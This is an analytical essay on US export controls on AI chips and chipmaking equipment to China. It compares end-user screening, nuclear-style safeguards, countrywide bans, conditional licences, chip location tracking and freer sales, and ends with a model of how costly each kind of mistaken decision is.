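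Two of those five had close ties to arms makers, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* (2008). One was the chipmaker Hua Hong NEC. China Electronics Corporation (CEC), which makes military electronics as well as consumer goods, controlled it through a chain of companies. The US Justice Department had described another CEC subsidiary as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army". The second company made aircraft parts, and its owners were Boeing, the American materials firm Hexcel and AVIC I, a Chinese state group that built fighters and bombers.

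These links don't show that either company passed anything to the armed forces. The Wisconsin Project argued that the programme would make such transfers easy. An approved company could import more than it needed and give the surplus to a military affiliate. Exporters reported their shipments only once a year, and a company that broke the rules might lose only its approved status.

On-site reviews were supposed to prevent the misuse of equipment exported under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme. But China asked BIS not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed how to conduct the reviews, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. The programme also saved less work than BIS had hoped. By June 2008, only one of the three approved chipmakers had received any equipment under it.

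In 2024, BIS created a stricter version for data centres, for which China is not eligible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) comes closer than any earlier US rule to what AI chips would need. A data centre that wants approval must provide:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevents this
- an account of its dealings with organisations on several US government lists
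- a plan that explains how much computing each type of use requires
- its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials.

The government of the country hosting the data centre must also give assurances about the safe use of the technology. After approval, the data centre reports twice a year on which chips it has, how it is using them, who its customers are, and what those customers do with the computing power.

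BIS thus asked more of trusted data centres in other countries than it later asked of Chinese companies buying H200s. The January 2026 rule requires a list of remote users and a description of customer screening, but not half-yearly reports, agreement to on-site reviews or assurances from the Chinese government. Individual licences may add some of these. One reason for the difference may be that Beijing would probably refuse to give such assurances. Even the 2024 reports rely on customers' descriptions of their own work, and a laboratory could truthfully describe missile modelling as "fluid dynamics" without revealing its military purpose.

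### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more experience checking that civilian technology stays civilian. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the plant's records, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

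The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material early enough for other governments to respond. For plutonium, this quantity is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need to make a first bomb. The agency tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Even this is difficult at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits as well as the accounts. A fab has the same problem with yields, since the normal variation in the number of working chips can be much larger than a military order.

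A scheme for AI chips could copy the inventories, seals and cameras, and set a similar target, such as detecting the loss of 1,000 chips within a month. The number would be hard to choose because military work has no minimum number of chips, whereas a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. Sixteen chips were enough for the model that one PLA laboratory wanted to run.

Nuclear material has to change physically or leave the civilian plant before it can become part of a weapon. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, would have to enrich uranium far beyond the level a power station normally needs, and inspectors can measure that. An AI chip can switch from film recommendations to missile simulation without moving or changing physically.

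Inspectors of Chinese data centres would need some way to find undeclared chips as well as check declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency regularly inspected its declared material. After inspectors discovered the programme following the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement, voluntary for each country, that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

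Nuclear safeguards also rest on a legal bargain that does not exist for chips. Countries that accept full safeguards have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in return the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. China is one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only civilian facilities that China has offered. China has made no promise to keep advanced chips out of its armed forces, and it regards equipping them as its own business. A bargain over chips would have to offer Chinese companies something they wanted, such as a reliable supply, in return for letting inspectors in, and the Chinese government could end that access at any time.

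### Country-wide bans

Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the December 2026 hearing that she hadn't come across a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Americans disagree about which sales to allow when nobody can be sure who will benefit.

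For chipmaking equipment, McGuire wants a countrywide ban on sales to China. It would cover every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size all advanced fabs use, and all DUV lithography machines. Officials would need to know only what a tool is and that it is going to China. McGuire argues that such controls are relatively easy to implement and leave far fewer opportunities for diversion inside China. He thinks lists of companies can't keep up with how quickly Chinese fabs are built and how complicated their ownership is. Some unlisted fabs affiliated with Huawei are across the street from listed ones. Because he considers equipment the foundation of America's lead in technology, he says "our risk tolerance for failure should be very low".

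The main objection is that this would stop many harmless sales. Fabs also use 300 mm tools to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and China provides about 40% of the large toolmakers' revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the controls in the MATCH Act, the bill on allied chipmaking equipment, would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them. ASML has told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation (Stan).

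McGuire replies that China can't easily replace the tools. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, and he thinks a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, a generation that dates from 2004. He would also apply US rules to allied companies until their governments matched American controls, so that foreign competitors couldn't make the sales American companies had lost. That would address the American toolmakers' worry about losing business to rivals, but not the Dutch objection to Washington making the decision.

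A ban would also leave China with the machines it already has, including about 90 immersion machines from 2024 alone. Military use of those machines would be as hard to verify as before, which is partly why McGuire also wants to stop servicing them.

### Licences with conditions

The Trump administration allows some sales of AI chips but limits the chips' number and performance. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The January rule's conditions are also meant to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed American capabilities or supply, so the administration accepts some risk inside China as long as the United States stays ahead.

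Unlike screening, a limit on quantity reduces the harm from a mistaken approval even if nobody discovers the mistake. But the limit was not very tight. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips, nearly a third of them for companies on the Pentagon list. BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are something of a formality, but an exporter would need much longer to investigate a buyer's customers.

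Critics say that conditions can't make these sales safe. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told Congress that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's terms "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough". The administration answers that the H200 is not the most advanced American chip and that officials can reject any application. In November it restricted renting chips abroad, which the Bureau of Industry and Security presented as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing rules.

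Congress may soon reduce this discretion. According to Stan, the AI Overwatch Act, which is part of the defence bill, would stop officials from licensing sales of the strongest AI chips to companies in China. McGuire (2026) says in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the act would write the restrictions on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, into law for at least 18 months.

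### Sales with tracking

Supporters of the Chip Security Act would let companies keep exporting AI chips if someone could show afterwards that the chips had not been smuggled. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows why this appeals to them. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers abroad, a newly incorporated Singaporean company became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire, who takes these details from The New York Times, adds that Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips, which needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

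Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly still received chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire says one of these customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because it is in the United States. Nvidia's refusal to sell was therefore not enough, whereas a location requirement would have applied to the chips whoever sold them.

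The objection to tracking is that it shows where chips are but not who uses them. If Megaspeed's chips had stayed in Southeast Asia while a Chinese company used them remotely, the chips would have passed every location check. Supporters can reply that knowing where chips are is still better than not knowing. McGuire considers the number of chips diverted to China the most important question for the hearings, and Huang did not answer it. If the chips had been reporting their locations, investigators would at least have had an estimate.

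Tracking could also benefit honest buyers. A Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are has a better case for a quick licence than one that can only offer assurances. Tracking has the best chance of any of the proposals of reducing both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, though mainly outside China.

### Freer sales

Nvidia argues that restrictions hurt the United States because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. On this view, every refused sale gives Huawei revenue, experience, and customers whose software will run on its chips. Eventually the PLA could buy equally good chips at home, and Washington would have lost any influence over them. Huang appeals to the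 national interest, telling senators that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

FDD's witness objected that China will develop its own chips whatever Nvidia sells. Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better". If Beijing sees Nvidia's chips as temporary help, selling more of them would help China catch up faster without making it dependent on them.

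Nvidia has a good reply, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying H200s. It would have had little reason to do this unless it thought the imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. But this also shows that Beijing can end the dependence when it likes, so it is unclear how much influence the sales would give Washington.

The history of chipmaking equipment is also ambiguous. In 2008, when Chinese fabs could still buy most foreign tools, GAO reported that China might soon have its own equipment for making chips close to the state of the art. McGuire's estimate of 90 nm in 2025 suggests that this didn't happen, so forecasts of rapid substitution deserve some scepticism. But as restrictions grew between 2020 and 2023, Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market more than doubled, to 3.2%. Both facts fit Nvidia's argument that open sales hold Chinese suppliers back. They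 also fit McGuire's argument that the tools are very hard to copy, since the Chinese share was still small after doubling.

### Beijing's view

China's government objects to the controls themselves as well as to inspections. It says the United States stretches the concept of national security too far, and it regards nearly all of this trade as ordinary commerce, which the controls disrupt for companies everywhere. In December 2022 it challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States answered that the organisation was not the right body to judge national security matters. In Beijing's view, Washington has no right to decide which Chinese organisations may use advanced chips, so better verification would not make the controls legitimate.

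PLA units have asked for Nvidia chips by name, and a military university obtained Cadence's tools, so the military connection is real. China also restricts sales for military reasons, though its officials can reply that they were retaliating. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users, which means its own exporters must also judge whether a buyer is a military user.

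Some American statements support Beijing's complaint that the export controls aim at more than military use. McGuire wants to slow China's production of older chips partly because he fears that China will dominate that market, with 47% of world output by 2027. FDD's witness warned that H200s would help Chinese companies compete with American AI developers and cloud providers, and Mast wants to keep powerful AI from boosting China's economy as well as its military. These aims may be reasonable, but inspecting end-users could not achieve them, because a sale to a buyer proven to be entirely civilian would still strengthen Chinese industry.

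### The cost of each mistake

Much of the disagreement comes down to how bad it is to approve a military supplier by mistake, compared with refusing a civilian firm by mistake. The invented screening example can put numbers on this. Refusing the 135 flagged firms turns away 95 civilian firms to stop 40 suppliers, or about 2.4 for each supplier. Refusing the cleared firms as well turns away another 855 to stop the remaining ten, or about 86 for each. The best policy therefore depends on the relative harm:

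| Harm of a mistaken approval, compared with a mistaken refusal | Best policy |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 2.4 times as great | Sell to everyone, including flagged firms |
| Between 2.4 and 86 times as great | Sell to the cleared firms |
| More than 86 times as great | Sell to no one |

The screen affects the decision only in the middle range of the table. McGuire's very low tolerance for failure puts him near the bottom, at least for equipment. Nvidia is nearer the top because it believes the PLA hardly needs American chips and each refusal helps a Chinese competitor. If Nvidia is right about competitors, a mistaken refusal also does military harm, though later. The administration's H200 policy makes most sense somewhere in the middle.

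More accurate observation would widen the middle range. A screen that caught 48 of the 50 suppliers and wrongly flagged only 19 other firms would be worth following for anyone who put the ratio between about 0.4 and 466, so people with very different views of the danger could agree on which firms to supply. Resale narrows the range. If each cleared firm has a 1% chance each year of passing chips to a military user, then over three years the upper limit of 86 falls to about 23. A ban becomes the better choice for many people who would otherwise have accepted licences, so monitoring after the sale can matter as much as choosing the right buyer.

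The ratio also depends on the product. One lithography machine can make chips for hundreds of customers over many years, and no one could trace them all, so a mistaken approval does a lot of harm and is hard to detect. Mistakenly approving a small batch of AI chips does less harm, but a buyer can pass them on much more easily. Outside China, location checks and customer records could reduce both kinds of mistake for AI chips fairly soon, if the host governments cooperate. Inside China, officials can count the chips and machines when Beijing lets them in, but they have no reliable way to find out whom the products are used for.
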